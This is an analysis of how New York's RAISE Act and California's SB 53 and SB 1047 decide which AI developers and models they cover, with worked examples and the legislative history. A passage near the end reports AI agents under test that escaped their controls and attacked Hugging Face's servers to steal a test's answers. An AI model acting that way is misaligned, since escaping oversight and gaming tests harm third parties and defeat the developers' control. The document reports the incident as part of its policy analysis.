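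| Compute cost | Compute used in training, at average market prices | Same, at average published prices | Compute used in the final training run, at average published prices |
| Company about to train its first qualifying model | Publish a safety protocol first | Send a safety protocol to the state first | No duty |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the safety rules | 5% of total compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | Same as print A |

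Moving the $5 million figure mainly helped large developers with cheap distilled models. If a company with a $300 million flagship model spent $50,000 on a distilled copy, the March text would have required a safety protocol for the copy, but the June text would not. The change also stopped cheap distilled models from counting towards a company's $100 million total.

The new wording on compute cost also narrowed the act. Developers run many experiments before training a full-size model, and some large runs fail. A company that spent $40 million on trials and $90 million on the final run might have had a $130 million model under the March wording, but it had a $90 million model under the wording that passed. The word "published", which the New York State Senate added in print A, probably widened the act slightly, because big customers often negotiate discounts from cloud companies' list prices.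 It also meant that outsiders could look up the price.

Lawmakers left a gap during training when they dropped the rule about companies planning their first model. A start-up halfway through training its first frontier model was not yet a large developer, so it would not have had to report the theft of the half-trained model. The act would have covered the start-up only once training was complete, before the model's release. SB 53 covers a developer from the day it starts training its first frontier model.

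The switch to fixed penalties raised the maximum penalty for a first violation for the smallest companies the bill covered and lowered it for the largest. The maximum rose from $5 million to $10 million for a company that had spent $100 million on frontier models, and fell from $50 million to $10 million for one that had spent $1 billion. It stayed the same for a company that had spent $200 million.

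Lawmakers removed the yearly audit from the bill three days before the vote, so it was already gone before Hochul's rewrite. In the act as passed, the $5 million figure applied only to distilled models.

### Why the sponsors used spending

Bores told Transformer that he sent leading AI companies a first draft around the autumn of 2024 and a second that December (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). The obvious model for a new bill was SB 1047, which Newsom had just vetoed and which was based on compute and cost. Neither state had a revenue-based bill to copy yet, so Bores and Gounardes faced the choice between spending and revenue only later, when they defended their text against SB 53.

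Bores argued in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that competition pushes companies to test their models less. If one company tests a model for six months while a rival tests for three and releases first, the more careful company loses customers and cuts its own testing to three months for the next model, and then to two. He wanted a legal minimum for every company that spends over $100 million training the most capable models, so that none could gain by skipping tests. He argued that New York had done something similar in cybersecurity by requiring companies that handle people's data to take reasonable precautions and report breaches.

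A spending test suits this argument better than a revenue test, because a well-funded laboratory with no sales can still release a powerful model early and force its rivals to hurry. Bores told Transformer that companies face an "extremely strong incentive to take a shortcut on their safety plan", and the article mentions the need to raise money as one source of pressure. That pressure may be greatest for a company that depends on investment.

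Transformer gave Safe Superintelligence, the start-up led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, as an example of a company that only New York's test would fully cover. It had no revenue but was thought to be carrying out large training runs. It is an imperfect example of Bores's race, since a company that sells nothing doesn't take customers from its competitors. But the act's first version also addressed danger inside the laboratory by defining "deploy" to include a company's own use of a frontier model, with exceptions for purposes such as developing and testing it. If Safe Superintelligence had trained a large enough model, it could have had to give the state a safety protocol even if it never released a product.

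### Were smaller firms caught?

Soon after the vote, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained about the bill's breadth and said it could pose a risk to "smaller companies", according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Anthropic had not taken an official position on the bill. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that the Chamber of Progress went further, calling the bill "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups. The bill's authors replied that it applied only to the largest AI companies, those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models. ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, likewise said the bill was designed to avoid discouraging start-ups and academic researchers.

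The bill's text supports the sponsors' argument much more than the Chamber of Progress's. An ordinary start-up that builds a product on someone else's model doesn't train anything with close to 10^26 operations. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bores for *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, estimated that the number of companies affected was in the high single digits or perhaps the low double digits, and said they were all extremely well resourced.

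Some critics described a broader bill than the one that passed. Alessi, in *New York needs balance in AI*, warned of new liabilities for start-ups and new compliance costs for small businesses that merely use AI. The act put no duties on a business for using a covered model, though the model's developer might have passed some costs on to customers. While the bill was still in committee, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, wrote that the bill's rules extended to models built on top of covered ones. That was true of distilled models, but the act had no general rule for fine-tuned ones. A summary on the legislative tracking site BillTrack50 (2025) joined the compute and cost tests with "or", though the act required both. Under the summary's version, a $100 million model would have been covered regardless of how much compute it used.

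Clark's narrower point is harder to dismiss. Under the act, a company with 40 employees, no customers and a $150 million training run would have had the same duties and the same $10 million maximum penalty as Google. Whether that is unfair depends on the law's purpose. The company could probably afford a safety protocol, but a $10 million fine could bankrupt it and would be negligible for Google. The percentage penalties in the March print had dealt with this better. Anthropic's answer, proposed on 7 July, was the exemption for low-revenue companies that California adopted.

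### The campaign against the bill

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, and the Chamber of Progress urged Hochul to veto the bill. The most visible opponent was the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer found that the group had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025 and had spent more than $100,000 since June on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google ads about the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times. Some of its Facebook ads called the bill bad for start-ups and included a form letter to the governor.

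The total was probably much larger. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a New York State Senate press release from Gounardes's office, mentions "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" without giving a breakdown. Bores distinguished companies that had commented seriously on his drafts from Californian venture capital groups that had declined to suggest changes and then paid for a campaign against the resulting bill.

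Bores was also running for Congress in Manhattan. Tech Brew (2025) reported in November that this had made him a target of Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC, which is a political fund that can spend without limit if it stays independent of candidates. In December the fund launched an advertisement against him that accused the RAISE Act of "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules". The primary was still months away, and Lapowsky suggested that the fund may also have been trying to influence Hochul's decision.

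The public arguments were seldom about whether to measure spending or revenue. According to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025), Bores said that opponents had fought hard against the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He compared the ban to stopping tobacco companies from selling a product they knew to be deadly. The trade groups complained about start-ups, a concern that a revenue test partly addresses. California's text had a revenue test and lacked the ban, so Hochul could address both objections by copying it.

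### The governor's rewrite

The legislature sent the bill to Hochul on 9 December, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025), a record of the bill's progress. That same day she proposed replacing its entire text with SB 53, almost word for word. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) both described her proposal as a close copy of the California law.

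Her draft replaced the $100 million spending test with a test of $500 million in annual revenue, left out distillation, and removed the release ban. The American Prospect, a political magazine, reported that the draft also lengthened the deadline for most incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days and cut the maximum penalty for any violation to $1 million.

According to Lapowsky, the draft went beyond what Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, had been asking for. Sources told her that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. Tech:NYC declined to comment. If the sources were right, Hochul was not simply following the wishes of the local industry, and she may have wanted California's text because it came from California.

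One of Lapowsky's sources had a different explanation: "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that campaign donations had no effect on government decisions. The timing fits the source's theory, but it was only a guess, and Bores, on the other side, had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Hochul also had a reason unrelated to lobbying. President Trump had said that week that he would sign an order to establish "One Rulebook" for AI, and some people were suggesting SB 53 as the basis for a national standard. A New York law that matched SB 53 would be easier to defend than one that added to the differences between states.

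Bores and Gounardes resisted Hochul's version. They had wanted a law stronger than California's, and lawmakers considered hers too weak to accept (Route Fifty, *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025). On 12 December, more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill unchanged (Field, *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*, 2025).

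But the sponsors were in a weak position. One source told Lapowsky that Hochul's message amounted to "Take it or leave it." If she did nothing before the end of the year, the bill would die by pocket veto, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The legislature cannot override a pocket veto, so the votes of nearly every Democrat and a majority of Republicans did not help the sponsors much.

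### What Hochul signed and what lawmakers promised

They reached a deal on 19 December. City & State (2025), which covers New York politics, described the outcome as a rewrite based on California's law, with a handful of changes to strengthen it. The sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and won a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, but they did not recover the spending test or the distillation test.

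The bill that Hochul signed that day did not include the California definitions or her other changes. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) cites a New York Times report that she signed the original bill and lawmakers agreed to make her changes the following year. The text that became law in December therefore still had the $100 million tests, the distillation clause, the release ban and penalties of up to $30 million.

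This made the new law easy to misread. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) compared the two states' laws that month using the spending and distillation tests. Its comparison accurately described the signed text, but both tests were about to be dropped. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* had to explain the state's procedure before describing what the law would require.

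Lawmakers kept their promise through a chapter amendment. Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on 8 January 2026 as S8828, and the New York State Assembly's *A09449 Summary* lists Bores as the sponsor of the identical Assembly bill. The two men had written the trigger that the amendment removed. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March.

The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law. The amendment postponed that to 1 January 2027, but Hochul signed it eight days after the original took effect. On a literal reading, New York had a spending test in force for those eight days. This probably made no practical difference, since every company concerned knew that the replacement had been agreed.

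### The trigger before and after

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one. The new article's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer closely follow SB 53's, including the rules on counting later training and adding affiliates' revenue.

| Part of the trigger | Text signed on 19 December 2025 | Text signed on 27 March 2026 |
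|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Any AI model | Foundation models |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations, except for distilled models | Over 10^26 operations for every model |
| Cost of one model | Over $100 million, or over $5 million if distilled | No test |
| Developer | Over $100 million in total on frontier models | Lower tier: any frontier developer. Upper tier: over $500 million in revenue the year before |
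| When coverage starts | Once the developer has trained a frontier model | When the developer begins training one |
| Buyer of all rights in a model | Takes over the seller's duties | No equivalent rule |
| Universities | Exempt when doing academic research | New York universities exempt when doing academic research on AI; Empire AI also exempt |

Empire AI is a consortium that provides computing for research in New York. California has no exemption for universities (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). New York kept one but limited it to its own institutions, so a university in another state that trained a frontier model and made it available in New York would have a developer's duties. Few universities can afford to train such a model, so the change is unlikely to affect any of them soon.

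The amended act covers some developers that the original left out. A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations when computing costs $1 a chip-hour spends only $83 million, so the original cost test would have excluded it, but the amended act covers it. The difference between the two versions will grow as computing gets cheaper, because the compute threshold no longer depends on price. In October 2025, Gluck had noted that the separate lower tier of California's law might likewise cover more companies than the RAISE Act would.

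The change loosened the rules for companies with large training budgets and little revenue. For example, a company might have $50 million in revenue and have spent $278 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the December text, it would have needed a safety protocol and could not have released the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A first violation could have cost it $10 million. Under the March text, it must report serious incidents and publish the same seven basic facts about its model that California requires. The amended act sets no civil penalty if the company fails to do so, because its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

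Lapowsky wrote that major provisions of the RAISE Act would stop applying to developers without much revenue. The safety plan requirement does stop applying to them, but the law still covers them in its lower tier. The companies that lose every duty are those with no model of their own above 10^26 operations, such as a developer that has spent over $100 million on distilled models. The new definition of "deploy" also excludes a company's use of its own model, so a lower-tier developer that only uses its model internally doesn't have to publish anything.

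### Consistency and its price

Hochul's stated reason for the changes was consistency between the states. Bores had sought the same consistency in another bill, to stop employers from claiming inventions that their workers made in their own time. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had copied California's rule exactly because companies dislike having to follow a different version in each state. The technology industry supported the bill even though it restricted employers.

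New York had good reason to match SB 53's rules on counting operations, since two states could otherwise reach different totals for the same model. It had less reason to match the revenue test, because a company knows roughly what it has spent on training and could easily check that figure against $100 million. Most of the expense of having two laws comes from their duties, and New York could have adopted California's duties while applying the fuller set to more companies.

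DLA Piper thought it unclear whether any developer would fall under only one of the two laws. If none did, using the same test in both states made compliance no easier. If some did, they were likely to include the well-funded companies without revenue that Bores and Gounardes had meant to cover. Sparing those companies made the laws more consistent, but it was also a choice about who should carry the heavier duties.

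As a compromise, lawmakers could have adopted California's definitions but let a company enter the upper tier through either $500 million in revenue or $100 million in spending on frontier models. At 2024 prices, a training run of 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million, so this law would have put almost every frontier developer in the upper tier. That was close to the sponsors' original aim, but it would have defeated the purpose of having two tiers.

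Lapowsky's sources objected more broadly that the largest developers already had to follow SB 53, so a copy in New York would add little except a second attorney general who could enforce it. One source saw little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill. Another said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that her proposal would turn it into a ceiling. These comments were about the first draft. They are less fair to the final law, because the sponsors won back some of what they had lost, but the final law still places the main duties on the same companies as the draft did.

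The two states' laws still differ in what they require. New York requires frontier developers in both tiers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, while California usually allows 15 days. Both states set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, but New York's rises to $3 million for later ones. Large frontier developers in New York must also register with a new state office and pay towards its costs. California's law protects whistleblowers, but New York lawmakers cut such protections from their bill on 9 June 2025, and the amendment did not restore them.

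## Which developers and models would each version catch?

Six invented developers show how the versions differ. Each trained a foundation model from scratch unless its description says otherwise. All their models are available in New York, and none of the developers has affiliates. The costs below assume the same H100 speed as before and a price of $2 an hour, or $1 for the last developer. The lab's older model and the models that other firms fine-tune or distil each took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

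"Full duties" means the heaviest duties that a version imposed on any developer, so the term covers much heavier duties under SB 1047 than under SB 53. SB 53 as signed and the RAISE Act as amended treat all six developers alike.

| Developer | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, 8 July | SB 53, 17 July | RAISE Act, as passed | SB 53 as signed; RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue and one run of 2 × 10^26 operations | Full duties | Full duties | None | Full duties | Basic duties |
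| Company with $20 billion in revenue whose largest run is 6 × 10^25 | None | None | None | None | None |
| Lab with $2 billion in revenue, one frontier model and a stronger new model of 8 × 10^25 | Full duties, old model only | Full duties, both models | Full duties, both models | Full duties, old model; new one too if distilled | Full duties, old model only |
| Firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model with 4 × 10^25 operations | Full duties | None | Probably none | None | Probably none |
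| Firm that distils another company's frontier model for $6 million | None | None | None | None | None |
| Company whose run of 1.2 × 10^26 cost $83 million | None | Full duties | Full duties if revenue exceeds $100 million; otherwise none | None | Full duties if revenue exceeds $500 million; otherwise basic |

### What decides each case

The start-up's training run costs about $278 million, so it meets every computing threshold, but the company's revenue is below every revenue threshold. If a company like Google took control of the start-up, the affiliate rule in SB 53 as signed would immediately put it in the upper tier. Under the 17 July text, it would have had no duties even as a Google subsidiary.

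No version covers the company with $20 billion in revenue, however many people use its models. It could train ten separate models of this size in a year, spend about $833 million on computing and still have no duties, because none of the measures adds up operations across unrelated models. The first RAISE Act added up spending, but only on models that already qualified as frontier models. But further training of the same model would count, and another 4.1 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would move the company directly into the upper tier of SB 53 as signed.

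The July versions of SB 53 covered both of the lab's models, but the signed law covers only the older, weaker one.

Coverage also depends on how the lab made the new model. If it trained the old frontier model further with 8 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 as signed would add the original run to the total, and the new model would be covered. SB 1047 would have covered it too, since that much fine-tuning costs about $111 million and easily passes both of the bill's fine-tuning tests. If the lab started from scratch, neither SB 53 nor SB 1047 would cover the new model. If it trained the new model on the old one's outputs, the first RAISE Act might have applied, but its distillation clause described a smaller model with similar or equivalent abilities, and it is debatable whether that includes a model more capable than the original.

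Only SB 1047 clearly covers the firm that fine-tunes someone else's model. The firm's 4 × 10^25 operations cost about $56 million, and the bill's $10 million test would have excluded it only if computing cost less than 36 cents a chip-hour. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the amended RAISE Act covers them. That is sensible, given the law's loose wording, but this firm's own training used less than half of the 10^26 operations that a frontier developer must use or intend to use. Its $56 million would also have fallen short of the $100 million total that the first RAISE Act required.

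New York's distillation clause doesn't cover the firm that distils a model for $6 million, though it seems to have been written for just such a firm. The model would have counted as a frontier model, but the firm would have been covered only if it had spent more than $100 million, which would have taken 17 such models. No version of SB 53 comes close to covering the firm, because $6 million buys only about 4.3 × 10^24 operations.

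Because SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act used a cost test, Google could have trained this $83 million model without having any duties for it under either one. Under the current laws, Google would have full duties for the model, and a small company that trained it would have the basic ones.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The lab with a strong model below the threshold is the most realistic of the six. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Many used considerably less, and some of them had pushed the frontier of what models can do.

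The article was about a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the trend in his company's pretraining loss. He suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply. A limit on loss could catch an efficiently trained model that a compute threshold misses, but Kaplan pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning.

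Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same statement about compute on X. He added that people often overestimate the compute needed to train Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心.

### Does Anthropic count what the law counts?

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Both states also count this later training, which is the item most likely to make a difference. If the figure left it out, a model at 9 × 10^25 operations could easily be over the legal threshold.

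They might still differ over models that a company trains in several rounds. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov, whose 2024 article supplied the $2 price for an H100, guessed that both Anthropic and OpenAI keep training existing base models and release the results as new versions. The law adds the rounds together, so a company that counted only the training since its last release could wrongly conclude that its model isn't covered.

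Numerical precision also complicates the count. Chips can do arithmetic with 16-bit numbers or with shorter, less exact 8-bit ones, and the laws count each operation the same either way. Nesov notes that older chips usually do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, and that Nvidia's new Rubin chips do it 4.4 times as fast. An outsider who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, therefore also needs to know the precision to work out the number of operations. A run of 6 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits would be 1.2 × 10^26 at 8 bits on the older chips, in the same time and for the same money.

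Numerical precision would have mattered even more under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act because of their $100 million cost test. At $2 a chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million in 16-bit arithmetic, but about $69 million in 8-bit if that doubles the speed. A developer could have brought a run of that size below $100 million in 2024 just by changing the number format.

### Which Claude models are probably above the threshold

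If "most" has its ordinary meaning, at least one Claude model released in 2026 reached 10^26 operations. Nesov thought the statement was consistent with larger totals for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. He guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below the threshold.

These are one outsider's guesses, and he had just revised his earlier ones because of the disclosure. He had estimated that the first stage of training for the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations at 8-bit precision. That estimate put the models at three times SB 53's threshold, though they were probably below it. After the disclosure, he cut his estimate of the chips used from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, and thought Anthropic had probably used 16-bit arithmetic.

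SB 53 does little to help outsiders better determine which models it covers. The seven basic items in a transparency report do not include the model's training compute, and large developers do not have to add it. A company may also publish such a report voluntarily for a model below the threshold, so the existence of a report does not show that the law required it. New York will provide some help from 2027. Cooley notes that the state's new office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that file disclosure statements. The list will show which companies consider themselves covered, but not which of their models are covered.

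### What the company owes for a model below the threshold

Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so one model trained with more than 10^26 operations keeps it in the upper tier, however efficiently it trains later models. Training efficiency does affect which models its duties apply to.

A company already in the upper tier might train a new model using 8 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the duties in the 8 July version of SB 53, and in its September analysis it described those in the version Newsom signed.

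| Matter | SB 53, 8 July | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Must include the model, or explain why it poses no material catastrophic risk | Need not mention it |
| Report at release | Results of risk assessments, steps taken in response and the access given to outside testers | None |
| Company's own use of the model | Publish any assessment of catastrophic risk | None |
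| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Reporting encouraged |
| Misleading statements about its catastrophic risk | Prohibited | Prohibited only for frontier models |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection for employees who work on these risks |

Developers often publish detailed safety reports on models below the threshold, but SB 53's rule on misleading statements does not cover false claims about catastrophic risk in those reports. Other laws against deceiving the public might apply.

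This fits poorly with the law's purpose. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a page that reproduces the definitions, "frontier model" should apply to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development." Yet some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 are not frontier models under SB 53. SB 1047's original performance clause would almost certainly have covered them, but SB 53 never had one.

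The disclosure struck backslashN as very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because building a dangerous model might take less compute than expected. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. In his example, Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and better methods developed in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. A new model as capable as Fable 5.0 would then need about 10^26 operations.

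He meant his example to be mildly reassuring, since a developer would still need a very large training run, but it is less reassuring for SB 53. A model trained with exactly 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, because the law requires more than that, and any further gain in efficiency would put an equally capable model clearly below the threshold. Anthropic would still have duties for its larger models, but a company whose only large model was this one would have none.

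The disclosure also concerns only models that Anthropic released. 机器之心 points out three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November 2026, the last much more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. Anthropic has not said how much compute they took. If any exceeded 10^26 operations, Anthropic's duties on internal use already apply to that model. Nesov also expected a much larger training run to start in January 2027, at perhaps 1.5 × 10^27 operations, or fifteen times the threshold.

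### Other companies

Anthropic's figures do not mean that the whole industry trains below the threshold. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure is a round number, given while arguing that a proposed threshold of 10^25 was far too low. It is compatible with Anthropic's statement if it describes only the largest runs.

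A run of 10^27 operations costs about $1.4 billion at $2 a chip-hour. The price would have to fall below 15 cents a chip-hour before SB 1047's $100 million test excluded it. So the choice between a compute test and a cost test hardly matters for flagship models of that size, but it does matter for the cheaper models that the same companies sell and for companies a year or two behind.

The Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* named Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of companies large enough to meet the $500 million test. To be covered, each must also have trained a model above the compute threshold.

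DeepSeek was below SB 53's threshold when the bill became law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the law would not cover the company's latest models, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hijacking means taking control of an AI agent, such as through instructions hidden in a web page, and jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

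### A covered company with nothing to report

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controls and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. About 700 agents joined the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

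Snow probably meant the threshold for a serious incident, not the 10^26 operations. Under the signed law, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. An alarming attack on a company's servers can fail to meet any of these conditions.

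The 8 July version of SB 53 would have been more likely to require a report, because it covered a developer's smaller models and counted a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead, but that bill's duties would have applied only if the model behind the agents had met the compute and cost tests.

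## Who can change the triggers, and have other laws copied them?

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so it matters who can lower that threshold and how quickly. SB 1047 would have let a state body lower it by regulation. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have given California's attorney general a similar power, but the final law leaves every change to the Legislature. New York also wrote its thresholds into the statute, though a new office there can make rules.

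### From regulator to adviser

In June 2024, SB 1047 gained a provision for updating its definition of "covered model". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis from that month, *SB 1047*, describes a Frontier Model Division that could make these updates from 2027. Under the final bill, a Board of Frontier Models, working with the Government Operations Agency, could have changed the definition's compute thresholds but not its cost tests.

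The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general, rather than a special board, redefine "large developer", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The bill's own definition would apply until 1 January 2027, or until the attorney general adopted a regulation to replace it. The committee cited gains in training efficiency as one reason for this power and thought the attorney general might add tests based on a model's capabilities or a company's finances.

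Without a new law, the attorney general could cover only "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. But the draft did not define "well-resourced", which need not mean high revenue. If the July revenue test exempted a start-up with $3 billion from investors and no customers, the attorney general could plausibly have covered it again.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies thought this gave one official too much power. In a letter that the committee reproduced, they objected to letting a body without AI expertise change the law with too little public input or legislative oversight. They suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might be a better way to keep the definition current, but they did not commit to it.

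The groups' point about expertise was fair. The attorney general would also have decided whom the law covered and then sued the companies that broke it. The complaint about public input was weaker, because the draft told the attorney general to consider the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. The groups also noticed that the attorney general didn't have to examine the evidence every year. The committee had described the updates as a requirement, but the text said only that the attorney general "may" adopt regulations.

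In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of this power among the changes made to satisfy opponents. Instead, the Department of Technology advises the Legislature each year, which is close to the review the trade groups had suggested.

| Measure | Who can update the trigger | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Board of Frontier Models with the Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | Compute thresholds only |
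| SB 53, July 2025 | Attorney general, by regulation | The definition of "large developer", but only to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier |
| SB 53, as signed | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Anything |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Legislature, with no regular review | Anything |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Legislature, with yearly reports from the new office from 2028 | Anything |

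Suppose tests in early 2027 showed that models trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a biological weapon. Under SB 1047, the board could have lowered the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25. At $2 a chip-hour, training a model with 8 × 10^25 operations costs about $111 million, so the model would also have met the cost test. At $1 a chip-hour, it would have cost $56 million and failed the cost test, which the board could not change. Training cost did not limit the attorney general's power under the July draft of SB 53.

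Under the signed law, the Legislature would have to pass a new bill to change the threshold. If a senator introduced one in January 2027 and it moved as fast as SB 53 did, it would take effect on 1 January 2028. If training became three times as efficient by then, as in Nesov's example, developers could build an equally capable model with about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, and a new threshold of 5 × 10^25 would already be too high to cover it. An agency would also need time to adopt a regulation, but it would not need a majority in two houses.

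### What the Department of Technology must weigh

The Department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its models had used. Under the signed text, which AGORA reproduces, the Department must recommend whether and how to update three definitions. "Frontier model" should cover foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" the developers of those models who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" the frontier developers that are well-resourced.

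Anthropic's disclosure gives the Department an obvious reason to recommend a lower compute threshold. The Department could also recommend a second way into the upper tier, besides the revenue test, for a laboratory with large investments and few sales. That tier is meant for well-resourced companies, and a company can be well-resourced because of what it has raised or spends.

The Department could also recommend covering fewer companies. If the leading models of 2029 took 10^28 operations to train, a company training its first model with 2 × 10^26 would be above today's threshold but far behind the frontier. The Department might then recommend a higher threshold, even if models of that size had become dangerous. The July draft told the attorney general to propose a remedy if lagging or poorer developers created a substantial risk. Under the signed law, the Department may raise the subject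 but does not have to.

The act also tells the Department what to take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations or guidance
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether people can tell, before they train or release a model, that the law will cover them
- how complicated it is to work out who is covered
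- whether anyone other than the developer can check the answer

The last three closely follow the Working Group's criteria for a good threshold. They favour changing the numbers over adding a new kind of test. For example, a compute threshold of 10^25 operations would match the European Union's, and a developer could estimate before training whether its model would exceed it. It would cover a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations but not the model underlying DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24. It would also cover companies whose largest training run cost as little as $14 million at $2 a chip-hour, although those with modest revenue would have only the basic duties.

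A test of dangerous abilities does worse on these criteria, and a spending test falls in between. The Department only has to consider the criteria, so it could still recommend either test. The Assembly committee said in September that the recommendations might include criteria based on a model's capabilities.

Unlike the July draft, the final version of SB 53 says the Department "shall align" its recommendations with a definition in a federal law or regulation, to the extent that the definition is consistent with the act's purposes. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25, the Department would normally have to recommend the same figure. It could recommend a different one by arguing, for instance, that the lower threshold would burden smaller companies behind the frontier, which the Legislature's findings say the law should avoid.

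### Can New York's office change the definitions?

The amended RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate, contains the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and makes an office in the Department of Financial Services responsible for implementing the act. From 1 January 2028, the office must send a yearly report to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two committees. The report can include recommended updates to the act, but the reporting provision has no criteria for judging the definitions, as California's law does.

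The office also has some power to make rules. The codified law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), has a section headed "Rulemaking authority". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's article *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority "broad". Another legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), also says the new office received it.

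The office can probably administer the act's thresholds but not change them. A general power to make rules does not normally let an agency replace a number written into a statute. The act's definitions also do not refer to any regulation, whereas the July draft of SB 53 explicitly delegated its definition to the attorney general.

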